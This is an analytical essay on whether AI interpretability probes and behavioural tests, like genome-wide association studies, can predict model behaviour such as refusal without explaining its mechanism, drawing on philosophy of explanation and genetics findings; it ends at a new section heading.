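# Prediction without mechanism: what genome-wide association studies suggest about behavioural tests and probes of AI models

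## Prediction, explanation and control: the question and its terms

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests a very large number of DNA variants, one by one, for statistical association with a trait, such as a disease, height or blood pressure. A laboratory reads each participant's DNA at a million or more positions, and researchers test at each position whether people with one version differ in the trait, on average, from people with another. With so many tests, some associations will look strong by chance, so geneticists usually count one only if chance alone would produce an association that strong fewer than five times in a hundred million tests. One early study, in 2005, compared 96 people who had age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, with 50 who did not. By 2022, a study of educational attainment had 3 million participants. Most of the associations are weak, but geneticists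 can add up the estimated effects of many variants into a polygenic score, which predicts the trait in people outside the study. An associated variant marks a stretch of the genome where something may affect the trait, but the study does not by itself show how the variant acts, or even which gene it acts through.

People who study AI language models have similar tools. A behavioural evaluation judges a model only by its outputs to chosen inputs. For example, a tester might give a model ten thousand dangerous requests and count the refusals. Other tools examine a model's internal workings. A language model processes an input in a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. These numbers are the model's activations, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026),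 a paper on causal claims about the insides of language models, gives a made-up but typical case. A researcher takes texts labelled positive or negative in sentiment, records the model's activations at the twelfth layer for each one, and fits a weighted sum of those activations to the labels. The sum gives the right label for 92% of new texts.

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) and probes of AI models are both used to search many cases for small measurable features that accompany a trait, and both produce a formula that predicts the trait in new cases. Geneticists have had about two decades to find out what such formulas are good for. The question is whether their experience suggests that AI researchers will be able to predict what a model will do but understand little about how it does it.

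### The barometer and Hempel's thesis

Predicting a behaviour means saying, better than chance, when it will occur. Controlling it means being able to cause or prevent it. Explaining it means saying why it occurs or, in a more demanding sense, how the system produces it. In the best-understood parts of physics and engineering, the three tend to occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

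In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) came close to treating prediction and explanation as the same thing. They described an explanation as an argument whose premises state general laws and particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow deductively from the premises, the laws must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass first, and the expanding glass gives the mercury more room. The mercury then warms too, and it rises because it expands more than glass does. The laws of thermal expansion and conduction, together with the facts about the tube, entail both the drop and the rise.

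Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only pragmatically, in whether the event is already known when the argument is given. An argument that explains an event would have been a prediction if someone had written it out beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim also wrote that explanation is important because of its "potential predictive force", which allows people to anticipate events and, to some extent, control their surroundings.

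Hempel later split the thesis into two claims, that every explanation could have served as a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim is the relevant one for GWAS and probes. If it were true, a sufficiently accurate probe would by itself explain what the model does.

The standard counterexample is the barometer, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon discusses in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. When the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, a storm follows. If we suppose that this is a law without exceptions, the law and the reading together entail the storm, and the argument meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements. Yet the reading does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions in the region cause both. Salmon also gives the example of the tides. Long before Newton, sailors could accurately predict the tides from the position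 and phase of the moon, but they had no explanation until Newton supplied the causal connection. By 1965 Hempel himself regarded it as an open question whether every prediction is an explanation.

An accurate predictor can also fail to explain for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* retells two examples. In the first, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow cannot explain the height because it is an effect of the height. In the second, all men who regularly take birth-control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why he does not become pregnant.

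Salmon has a more everyday example, which is perhaps the closest to a probe. Someone who has tried several figs from a tree and found them all tasteless warns a friend who is about to bite into another. The warning is sensible, although the person reasons from some instances to another without using any law of nature. Polygenic scores and probes work in the same way, using labelled cases to make a guess about an unlabelled one.

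The claim about explanations also has a problem if statistical explanations are allowed. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people who have gone through the earlier stages untreated, so untreated syphilis explains it. But only about a quarter of untreated patients develop paresis, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Likewise, somebody could understand why an AI model occasionally does something dreadful and still predict poorly when it will happen.

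In 1971 Salmon tried to build a theory of explanation on richer sets of correlations than the barometer's single one, but he later abandoned it. Different causal arrangements can generate the same statistics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose that air pressure drives both the barometer's needle and the storm. Needle and storm will then be correlated, but not among days with the same pressure. Now suppose, absurdly, that the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm. The pattern of correlations will be the same. More records of these three quantities would therefore not show which arrangement is right, but pushing the needle down and seeing whether it rains would.

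### What an explanation adds

Pushing a barometer's needle by hand illustrates the basic idea of the interventionist account of causation and explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward worked out in most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causal relationships as "potentially exploitable for purposes of manipulation and control". If C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Woodward adds the condition that any effect the change to C has on E must come through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example. If the experimenter pushes the needle down because the sky looks black, a storm afterwards doesn't show that moving the needle causes storms.

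On this account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength is λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire. The same law gives the field that would result if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field.

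Explanations of this sort are better when their generalisations hold over a wider range of interventions. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, holds until the stretching damages the spring. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a vastly larger range. A probe does rather badly by this standard, because a researcher can use it to predict what to expect when they find different activations in the model, but not what would happen if they changed the activations themselves.

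Mechanists require more of an explanation than interventionists do. Machamer, Darden and Craver defined mechanisms in 2000 as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares their definition with four rivals from the same period. A common example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that runs along a nerve cell. To explain its mechanism, a biologist describes the cell's membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. An explanation of this kind is a decomposition, which identifies the parts of a whole, what each does and how they combine. A trial that randomly assigns a drug can establish that the drug causes recovery. On the interventionist view that already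 explains something, but most mechanists would say that the trial does not identify the mechanism.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. Hodgkin and Huxley's original model of the action potential included the opening and closing of channels but did not identify the molecules responsible, so Craver calls it a sketch of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. AI models are an extreme case, because anyone with a language model's files can list every number in it and every operation it performs. That list would not explain why the model refused a request. An explanation would also need to identify which parts matter and describe how they work together.

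Mechanists stress organisation, the way parts work together, because it distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts organised systems with aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of their parts. Polygenic scores and the simplest probes are sums, but this does not show that the traits they predict are sums too. A sum may roughly predict the properties of a highly organised system, just as one can estimate a car's price from its weight and engine size.

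Traits with a great many small causes are also awkward for the mechanist account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Machamer's favoured version, which identifies causation with particular activities such as pushing or firing, cannot make sense of polygenic effects, those to which many genes contribute. Woodward's definition of a mechanism requires that each part's behaviour be changeable independently of the others. Later authors settled on a minimal definition without that requirement, under which a mechanism is any set of parts that produces the behaviour in question through what the parts do, how they affect one another and how they are arranged. A system whose parts cannot be changed independently may therefore have a mechanism in the minimal sense but not in Woodward's.

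### Three levels of evidence about refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their running example.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which of them the model refuses, and asks whether h, the activations at some layer or some recoding of them, helps to predict y, whether the model refuses. It does if p(y | h) differs from p(y), that is, if knowing h changes the probability of refusal. The researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the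 refusal, as the weather does in the barometer example.

To intervene, the researcher replaces the activations h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the rate of refusal with the ordinary rate. Pearl's notation distinguishes setting h from observing it. The probability of refusal is p(y | do(h := h̃)) when someone has set h, and p(y | h) when h merely happened to take that value. If the rate differs from the ordinary one, the researcher can claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues deny that this shows it to be *the* mechanism of refusal, since other routes through the network may also produce refusal. Nor does it show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Researchers often go on to propose a circuit, a subset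 of the model's components, as the mechanism of one behaviour. Evidence from interventions supports such proposals but does not show that the proposed circuit is the only one that fits.

Counterfactual questions concern a single occasion. If a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, for example, we can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer applies only to that run of the model. Pearl's method for answering such a question has three steps: inferring from the record of the run which background factors were at work, changing the activation, and computing the outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, the usual experiments on language models include only the second step, because the other two require a model of how the underlying variables depend on one another.

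That verdict may be too strict for raw activations. A researcher who has the network's weights, the prompt and the random seed can rerun the same computation with one activation changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. The difficulty returns when the claim is about something like the model's recognition that a request is harmful, because someone then has to specify which activations make up that recognition and what stays fixed when it changes.

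In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the evidence behind each claim with the level of evidence that its wording suggested. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on a table that assigns verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, and the researchers grant that some of these verbs may be mere convention in the field. So the figure probably reflects loose writing more than false findings. Still, a reader cannot tell from a sentence like "the model encodes sentiment at layer 12" whether anyone has intervened on the model.

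A GWAS belongs to the level of association, because geneticists observe which variants people carry rather than assigning them. A probe belongs there too. Behavioural evaluations are a mixed case. The tester chooses the inputs, and Joshi and colleagues count a change of prompt as an intervention. If a tester sends a model many requests, each once with a claim to be a nurse and once without, the difference in refusals is an effect of the claim. But because the tester changes only the input, the test can show how inputs affect outputs but not what the parts in between do.

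### The argument from genetics

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. GWAS predict a good many human traits, some of them well.
2. GWAS have yielded little knowledge of the mechanisms behind those traits.
3. Large behavioural evaluations and probes share the features of GWAS that are responsible for both outcomes.
4. So large behavioural evaluations and probes will predict what models do without explaining how models do it.

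The conclusion can be read in two ways. The first is that a predictor is not itself an explanation, which is nearly trivial, since the barometer example establishes it without any genetics. The second, more interesting reading is a forecast that researchers will keep collecting evaluations and probes and their predictions will improve, but explanations will not come out of this work. The barometer example does not support that forecast. Tide tables did not explain the tides, but they showed what needed explaining, and an explanation followed. Only a track record could justify the forecast, and the argument uses genetics to supply one.

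The first two premises are therefore claims about history, and they are less definite than they look. A claim that something predicts well has to specify a population and a standard of comparison. It also needs some assurance against distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a predictor was built on and those it is used on. For example, a barometer's reading falls steeply when the instrument is carried up a mountain, even under a clear sky. The correlation between falling readings and storms was real, but it depended on the barometer staying at one altitude, and someone who did not know why it worked would have had no reason to expect the failure. Whether there is "little knowledge of mechanism" also depends on what counts as such knowledge. A geneticist who shows that altering one variant changes a trait has explained something by Woodward's standard but hardly anything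 by Craver's.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which presupposes a diagnosis of why GWAS yielded little mechanism, if they did. One possible reason is that GWAS find only associations. Probes do too, so on this diagnosis the premise looks plausible, at least for probes. Another is that the traits studied are distributed, meaning that very many parts contribute to them and none contributes much. Whether refusal or deceit in a language model is distributed in this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours. A third is that following up an association in a living human being is slow, expensive and often forbidden. If that was the main obstacle, the analogy fails at the crucial point, because a researcher with access to a model's weights can intervene on any activation as often as they like, without needing anyone's consent. The three diagnoses may all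 be partly right, in which case a defender of the argument has to say how much each contributed.

### Two versions of the analogy

A GWAS compares many people. An analogous study of AI can compare many models, with each model corresponding to a person, or it can compare a single model's behaviour on many inputs, as most probes do.

| | GWAS | Many models | Many inputs to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
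| One case | a person | a model | one run on one input |
| What differs between cases | DNA variants | weights, size, training data | the input, and so the activations |
| The trait | height, or a disease | how often the model refuses | whether the model refuses this time |
| Number of cases | up to millions | as many comparable models as exist | as many inputs as anyone cares to run |
| What stays the same | most of the genome | perhaps the general design | every weight |

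The version with many models is closer to genetics and shares a problem with it. Variants and traits both follow ancestry, so a geneticist who ignores ancestry will find variants that seem to matter but only mark where someone's ancestors lived. Models are related too, because developers make new ones by further training old ones, and different developers use overlapping text. Two models may therefore refuse the same odd request because they share a parent model or training text. There are also far fewer models than people, so a study of this kind has less data. It can at best show why models differ from one another, which is a separate question from how any one of them produces the behaviour.

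The version with many inputs makes cases easy to collect but resembles genetics less. Nothing in it corresponds to a genome that varies, because the weights are the same in every run and activations are temporary states. A closer biological comparison is a doctor who takes thousands of readings from one patient and learns which ones precede a seizure. The doctor might learn to predict seizures well, but GWAS cannot show whether the doctor would also learn how they arise, because a GWAS does not follow one person over time. Evidence from genetics is relevant to probes only through the general features that the two methods share, such as their reliance on association and the number of small contributors.

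One limitation carries over to both versions, because a study of association cannot detect the effect of something that does not vary. A gene that everybody carries in the same form will show no association with any trait, even if people would die without it. Similarly, a probe cannot detect a component that does the same thing on every input, however much the behaviour depends on it. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about things that vary only together. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, no analysis of those texts can separate how the model handles one from how it handles the other. Researchers can solve this fairly easily by finding or constructing texts in which the two vary separately, but with human genomes they have to take the combinations that occur naturally.

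### Tan's comparison

Daniel Tan (2024) used genetics to argue the opposite case in *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, which explained why he was giving up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. He had looked for circuits behind refusal in a small open model, Gemma-2b, and found little of interest. He had come to think that the insides of models are messy and hard to explain simply. He compared using mechanistic interpretability to make AI safe to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. That approach is very powerful when it works, but some diseases still elude treatment despite all that is known about the genome. He compared behavioural work to testing treatments to see which of them help, as people did with inoculation long before Robert Koch developed the germ theory of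 disease.

Tan compares the study of genes to work on a model's internals, while the argument from genetics compares it to behavioural tests and probes. Both resemblances are real. Tan's comparison is based on the size of the parts, since genes are small, numerous and far removed from the disease, as neurons are from a model's goals. The argument from genetics is based on the method, the search for associations. A GWAS searches for associations among small parts, so it can serve as a warning about either approach. Both warnings apply to probes, because they look for associations among activations.

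Tan offers the comparison as an "intuition pump", based on about six months of his own research, so it would be unfair to treat it as evidence. But testing a treatment involves intervening, which the argument from genetics leaves out. The people who practised inoculation changed who fell ill, rather than only predicting it, without knowing how inoculation worked. If behavioural research on AI models resembles a drug trial, it may make up in control for what it lacks in explanation, and the GWAS is the wrong analogy for it.

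Some of the work that Tan admires does have this character. His examples include research on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to answer when someone asks what B is. The researchers intervened by choosing the training data, and a developer can use the resulting generalisation to work out what would happen under different data. Woodward could count it as an explanation, if a shallow one. A commenter on Tan's post argued that people fundamentally care about how a language model maps inputs to outputs, so where the internals are hard to understand but useful generalisations about that mapping are available, one may as well skip the internals. Tan largely agreed, and conceded that he wanted to understand function more than components. A benchmark score that merely records how often a model refused last month's prompts is more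 like a barometer reading and offers much less. The case for expecting "prediction without explanation" is strongest for passive behavioural tests like this.

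## How well genome-wide studies predict traits, and where the predictions fail

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) predict many human traits, some of them well. They do best on height, which a polygenic score predicts about as well as both parents' heights do. For most other traits the scores are much less accurate, and they tend to lose accuracy, sometimes nearly all of it, when geneticists use them on people unlike those in the original study.

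### From one variant to a score

At most of the positions that a GWAS tests, people carry one of two possible DNA letters. Everybody inherits one copy of the position from each parent, so a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. To study height, a geneticist fits a straight line to the data for one position:

height = a + b × (number of copies) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

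The slope b is the estimated effect of the variant, in centimetres per copy. The geneticist repeats this calculation at a million or more positions, usually ignoring all the other variants each time. For a disease, which people either have or don't have, a similar calculation estimates how each copy changes the odds. In *Open problems in human trait genetics*, Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022) count it as a strength that the method makes almost no assumptions about biology. With enough participants, it can in principle detect any association.

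Each regression also gives a p-value, the probability of finding a slope at least that far from zero if the variant had no association with the trait. Researchers in many fields accept a result when p is below 0.05. If a geneticist did that with a million independent variants unrelated to height, about 50,000 would pass. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the usual threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the study to about 5%. The human genome has far more than a million variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so tests of neighbouring variants largely repeat one another. According to Brandes and colleagues, geneticists assume that testing all the variants is equivalent to roughly a million independent tests.

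Geneticists call the correlation between neighbouring variants linkage disequilibrium. Because of it, a variant that doesn't affect the trait can pass the threshold if it lies close to one that does.

The strict threshold also excludes many real but small effects. *Polygene Risk Scores* (Woodward and Kendler, 2023), a philosophical study by an interventionist and a psychiatric geneticist, describes an example from the International Schizophrenia Consortium. The consortium's 2009 study found only one significant variant, with a p-value of 4.19×10⁻⁸, which was a disappointment. But Shaun Purcell, the lead author, added up the estimated effects of many variants and tested the total on a separate sample. The total distinguished patients from healthy people with a p-value of 2×10⁻²⁸, but it accounted for only 3% of the variance in liability to schizophrenia. A tiny p-value is good evidence that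 an association exists, but in a large sample even a very weak association will have one.

Purcell's total was an early polygenic score. In the simplest form of such a score, each variant's effect b counts once for every copy x that the person has:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Suppose three variants have effects on height of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 cm per copy. Someone with 2, 1 and 0 copies has a score of 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × (−0.1) = 0.8 cm. Someone with 0, 1 and 2 copies has a score of 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0 cm. The geneticist would predict that the first person is 0.8 cm taller than the second, other things being equal. Real scores use thousands of variants, or even a million, and software adjusts the effects to avoid counting a signal shared by neighbouring variants twice.

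Genes and their products interact all the time, so adding up genetic effects like this could make a score less accurate. One possible problem is that a variant's second copy may have a different effect from the first. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, looked for such differences in effects on years of schooling among 2.6 million people. They found no variants that passed the threshold, and they could rule out any common variant for which the difference mattered much. This suggests that the score loses little accuracy by treating the two copies' effects as equal. The test did not cover interactions between different variants, and it doesn't show that the underlying biology is simple.

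### Height, education and disease

The largest of these efforts is probably *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), which combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. A score built from those variants explained 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry who had not been in the study. A score built from about 1.1 million variants, including those that had not passed the significance threshold, explained 45%.

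The variance explained is the square of the correlation between the score and the trait, and it can make individual predictions seem more accurate than they are. If heights in a group have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the errors of a score that explains 40% of the variance will still have a standard deviation of about 5.4 cm. In Yengo and colleagues' data, the average height of the two parents explained 44% of the variance, roughly as much as the score from their study of 5.4 million people. Combining the two explained about 55%, because scores differ between siblings, who share the same parental average.

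More participants of European ancestry would not help much. The 12,111 variants lie in segments that make up about 21% of the genome, and common variants in those segments account for nearly all of the variation in height that common variants can explain in this group. That is a lot of DNA for one trait, though less than some readers of the omnigenic model might have expected, since that model holds that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects the trait.

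Okbay and colleagues studied educational attainment in about 3 million people of European ancestry and found 3,952 associated variants. One copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling. The full polygenic score explained 15.8% of the variance in years of schooling in one American sample and 12.0% in another with older participants. The previous study, with 1.1 million people, had reached 11–13%, so nearly tripling the sample size increased the variance explained by only a few percentage points.

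Scores like this separate groups much better than they predict individuals. In the younger American sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. Yet people with the same score differed so much in schooling that Okbay and colleagues say the score cannot meaningfully predict an individual's education. A score that explains 13% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 7%.

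Diseases are often even harder to predict. Okbay and colleagues found that, for ten common diseases, scores built for each disease explained only 1.2% of the variation on average. For schizophrenia, the share explained has risen from 3% to over 7% as samples have grown. So the first premise holds for height, and for many other traits if "predict" means doing better than chance, but genome-wide studies predict fairly few traits well.

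### Other ancestries

In a study by Yengo and colleagues, 12,111 variants explained 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry but only 9% among participants of African ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Three quarters of the people in the study had mainly European ancestry. The variants seem to work similarly across ancestry groups, since their estimated effects had correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. Yengo and colleagues conclude that most of the loss of accuracy probably comes from differences in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring variants people inherit together.

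In the invented example, the variant with an effect of 0.3 cm might not affect growth itself, but only mark a nearby variant that does. In a population where the two don't tend to occur together, someone with two copies of the marker would still get 0.6 cm added to their score, whether or not they carried the variant that affects growth. The user couldn't detect this error from the formula alone.

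Yengo and colleagues also built a score from their African-ancestry participants alone, fewer than 300,000 people. It used 453 variants and explained 8.5% of the variance in height among other people of African ancestry. The score from 4.1 million Europeans used 9,863 variants and explained 5.9% in one African-ancestry sample and 7.0% in another, so fourteen times as much data did not make up for the difference in ancestry. A probe trained on a very large set of prompts from one source may have the same problem when users write differently.

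Scores for education transfer even less well across ancestries than scores for height. The score of Okbay and colleagues explained 1.3% and 2.3% of the variance in two African-ancestry samples, respectively 11% and 15% of its accuracy among European-ancestry participants in the same surveys. They used British data to calculate how much accuracy the score should lose because of differences in variant frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. The actual loss was larger, by a wider margin than for height. Part of the extra loss may come from differences in environment, such as in what schools reward.

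Some scores remain more accurate than others when applied to a different population. Woodward and Kendler cite evidence that the scores for schizophrenia in East Asian and European populations are highly correlated. They cautiously suggest that a score that stays accurate across populations probably contains a larger share of causal variants.

### Family background

Because some variants are more common in some ancestries than in others, a GWAS can also pick up environmental causes. The standard example is a worldwide study of skill with chopsticks, which would find many variants that are merely more common in East Asia, where people grow up using chopsticks. To reduce this problem, geneticists adjust for the main patterns of ancestry in their data, but the adjustment is imperfect. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) describes how ancestry differences that remained after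 adjustment misled researchers into inferring that natural selection had acted on height within Europe.

Comparing siblings is a better check. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of any stretch of DNA at random, so full siblings' scores differ by chance, while they share their parents, their ancestry and usually their home. If the sibling with the higher score tends to stay in school longer, differences between families cannot be the reason.

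Okbay and colleagues used about 53,000 people whose siblings had also given DNA, and 3,500 people with DNA from both parents. They compared each score's overall effect with its direct effect, the part that remains after accounting for the parents' scores. The variance a score explains is proportional to the square of its effect, so a moderate drop in the effect means a larger drop in predictive power.

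| Trait | Direct effect as a fraction of the overall effect | Share of the variance explained that is due to the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.962 | 92.5% |
| Height | 0.910 | 82.8% |
| Cognitive performance | 0.824 | 67.9% |
| Educational attainment | 0.556 | 30.9% |

The education score explains about 13% of the variance on average, but its direct effect accounts for only about 4%. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, a 2019 study, had found a similar pattern. The effects of its scores were 48.0% smaller within families than between them for IQ and 48.9% smaller for school grades. For height they were 11.8% smaller, a difference that was not statistically significant.

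Some of the rest comes from the parents. A parent passes on only half of their DNA to a child, and the other half cannot directly affect the child's biology. Augustine Kong and colleagues built an education score from the half that parents had not passed on, and it still predicted the children's education. According to Woodward and Kendler, its effect was about a third as large as that of the DNA the children had inherited. Presumably some variants influence how parents bring up their children, so the children benefit whether or not they inherit the variants.

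Choice of partner matters too. Okbay and colleagues calculate that if people chose partners only for their education, couples' education scores would correlate at about 0.03, but the actual correlation was 0.175. Couples evidently resemble each other in other ways associated with the score, perhaps including where they grew up, and these other factors probably add to its predictive power.

None of this makes the education score a worse predictor among people like those in the original study. If anything, the family background it picks up improves its predictions. But most of the association is not an effect of the child's own DNA.

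### The red-haired children

Even a perfect comparison of siblings would not rule out one kind of environmental cause. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues imagined a society that mistreats red-haired children. Suppose it feeds them badly and keeps them out of good schools. They will do poorly on tests, and a GWAS of test scores will find the variants that cause red hair. Comparing siblings won't remove this effect, since a red-haired girl will do worse than her dark-haired brother for the same reason.

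Woodward and Kendler think that these variants are a cause of low test scores, in a minimal sense. If someone could change the variants at conception and leave everything else the same, including the discrimination, the child would have different hair and would do better on tests. In the chopsticks case, changing the variant would make no difference. Other philosophers deny that the variants are a genuine cause, and some critics of polygenic scores say that the discrimination is the real cause of the low scores.

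Woodward and Kendler attribute the disagreement to a very unstable causal relationship, which holds only as long as the society discriminates. Huntington's disease is at the other extreme, because anybody with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence will eventually develop it, whatever the rest of their genome or their surroundings. Both relationships pass the interventionist test, and a GWAS does not distinguish between them, but only the second supports a prediction about what would happen under different social arrangements.

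An intervention can establish a cause without revealing the mechanism. If a scientist altered the hair-colour variants and saw test scores rise, nothing in the result would show that the mechanism ran through the schools, and the scientist might spend years looking for an effect on the brain. Something similar could happen with a chatbot. If the company that runs it has a separate filter that blocks every mention of a certain chemical, a tester who deletes the chemical's name from a prompt will see the refusals stop, and may wrongly conclude that the model itself had been refusing.

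### Three kinds of missing heritability

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same DNA, with non-identical twins, who share half of it on average. They attribute any extra resemblance between identical twins to genes, assuming that identical twins do not also have more similar environments. This method puts the heritability of height at around 80%. But by 2010, as Young recounts, GWAS had found only about 40 variants for height, which together explained about 5% of the variation. Geneticists called the difference the missing heritability.

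In *Three Legs of the Missing Heritability Problem* (2022), Lucas Matthews and Eric Turkheimer argue that the problem consists of three separate gaps. The numerical gap is the difference between heritability estimates from twins and estimates from DNA. The prediction gap is the difference between how heritable a trait is and how well researchers can predict it from DNA. The mechanism gap is the lack of an explanation of how genetic variants produce the trait.

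Researchers have made the most progress on the numerical gap. They can estimate how much all the measured variants contribute together without identifying any particular one. They take thousands of people who are at most distantly related and test whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have more similar heights. In 2010 this method attributed 45% of the variation in height to the measured variants. The estimate rose to 56% in 2015, when researchers included rarer variants that they had inferred statistically. In 2019 a first estimate from whole genomes, which also contain the very rare variants, was 79%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, which would close the gap with estimates from twin studies.

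Young doubted that it was so simple. Two people who share a very rare variant probably inherited it from a recent common ancestor, and such people are also more likely to live in similar surroundings. The method could then count effects of the surroundings as effects of the variant. Estimates based on the random differences in how much DNA relatives share avoid most of this problem, and they were lower: 55% in Iceland and 68% when Young combined several samples of siblings. So twin studies may have overestimated the heritability of height, in which case part of the missing heritability never existed.

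In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analysed a much larger collection of whole genomes, 347,630 from UK Biobank. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the variants they measured accounted for about 88% of the heritability they estimated from family relationships. For many physical traits, little heritability now remains statistically unaccounted for.

The prediction gap has proved harder to close. A score requires an estimate of each variant's effect, and knowing that all the variants together account for, say, 70% of the variation in height does not provide one. The best score for height still accounts for 45% of the variation. Common variants can add little more in people of European ancestry, so most of the improvement would have to come from rare ones. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* points to rare variants outside the protein-coding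 parts of genes as a possible source of much of the remainder. But few people carry any given rare variant, so estimating its effect requires an enormous sample.

Matthews and Turkheimer mainly argue that closing one gap need not close the others, and research on height so far supports them. Geneticists could estimate that common variants accounted for 45% of the variation in height when they could name only a few dozen of those variants. They can now name thousands, which improves the predictions, but a list of variants and their effects in centimetres still does not explain how people grow. Turkheimer has long made a similar point about divorce, which is also heritable, although hardly anyone expects to find a biological mechanism for it.

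### Scores as trackers of causes

The most heated dispute over polygenic scores is about their use in social science. Supporters want sociologists and economists to include the scores in their studies routinely, so that they can separate the effects of upbringing or schooling from those of genes. Critics answer that scores for traits such as education inevitably reflect the environment as well as genes, and that no statistical correction will cleanly separate the two. The example of the red-haired children is one of their reasons. They also object that the scores add little to what twin studies had already shown and don't lead researchers to biological mechanisms.

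Woodward and Kendler concede that scores provide no information about mechanisms and that scores for social traits are often confounded. They also deny that a score is itself a cause of the trait. Raising a score by a given amount has no single effect, because the effect depends on which variants change. In the invented example, adding a copy of the second variant or removing both copies of the third would each raise the second person's score by 0.2 cm. If the second variant only marks a neighbouring variant, adding a copy will not change the person's height, while removing the third may make the person taller.

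Defenders of polygenic scores argue that a score can track causes without describing them. If a score predicts education because it is correlated with variants that affect education, a researcher can use it to hold those variants roughly constant without knowing which they are. Woodward and Kendler contrast this with someone 100,000 years ago who knew that winter follows autumn but had no idea why. The builders of a polygenic score at least intend it to pick up a particular kind of cause, and they can test how far it does by comparing siblings. Kong's study of the DNA that parents did not pass on to their children is perhaps the best argument for this view, because it used scores to reveal an effect of upbringing that a traditional twin study could not have isolated.

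Still, a score's usefulness as a control depends on how well it tracks genetic differences. A score that explains 13% of the variance in education leaves most of the relevant genetic differences uncontrolled if education is substantially heritable. Much of the score's predictive power also comes from family background, so a sociologist who adjusts for it will remove some of the effect of upbringing that they wanted to measure. Woodward and Kendler acknowledge this second problem. The problem is less serious for height.

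The results can also be hard to interpret. Among white Americans born early in the twentieth century, the education score predicted men's schooling better than women's. In later generations the difference shrank and then reversed. Woodward and Kendler read this as a plausible sign that women had gained opportunities. But the qualities that kept a woman in school in 1920 may have differed from those that kept her there in 1980, and the score may reflect only the later ones, because geneticists built it mostly on people educated later. The score can't be used to determine which explanation is right, and historians already knew that women had been kept out of universities.

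## How much mechanism genome-wide studies have found

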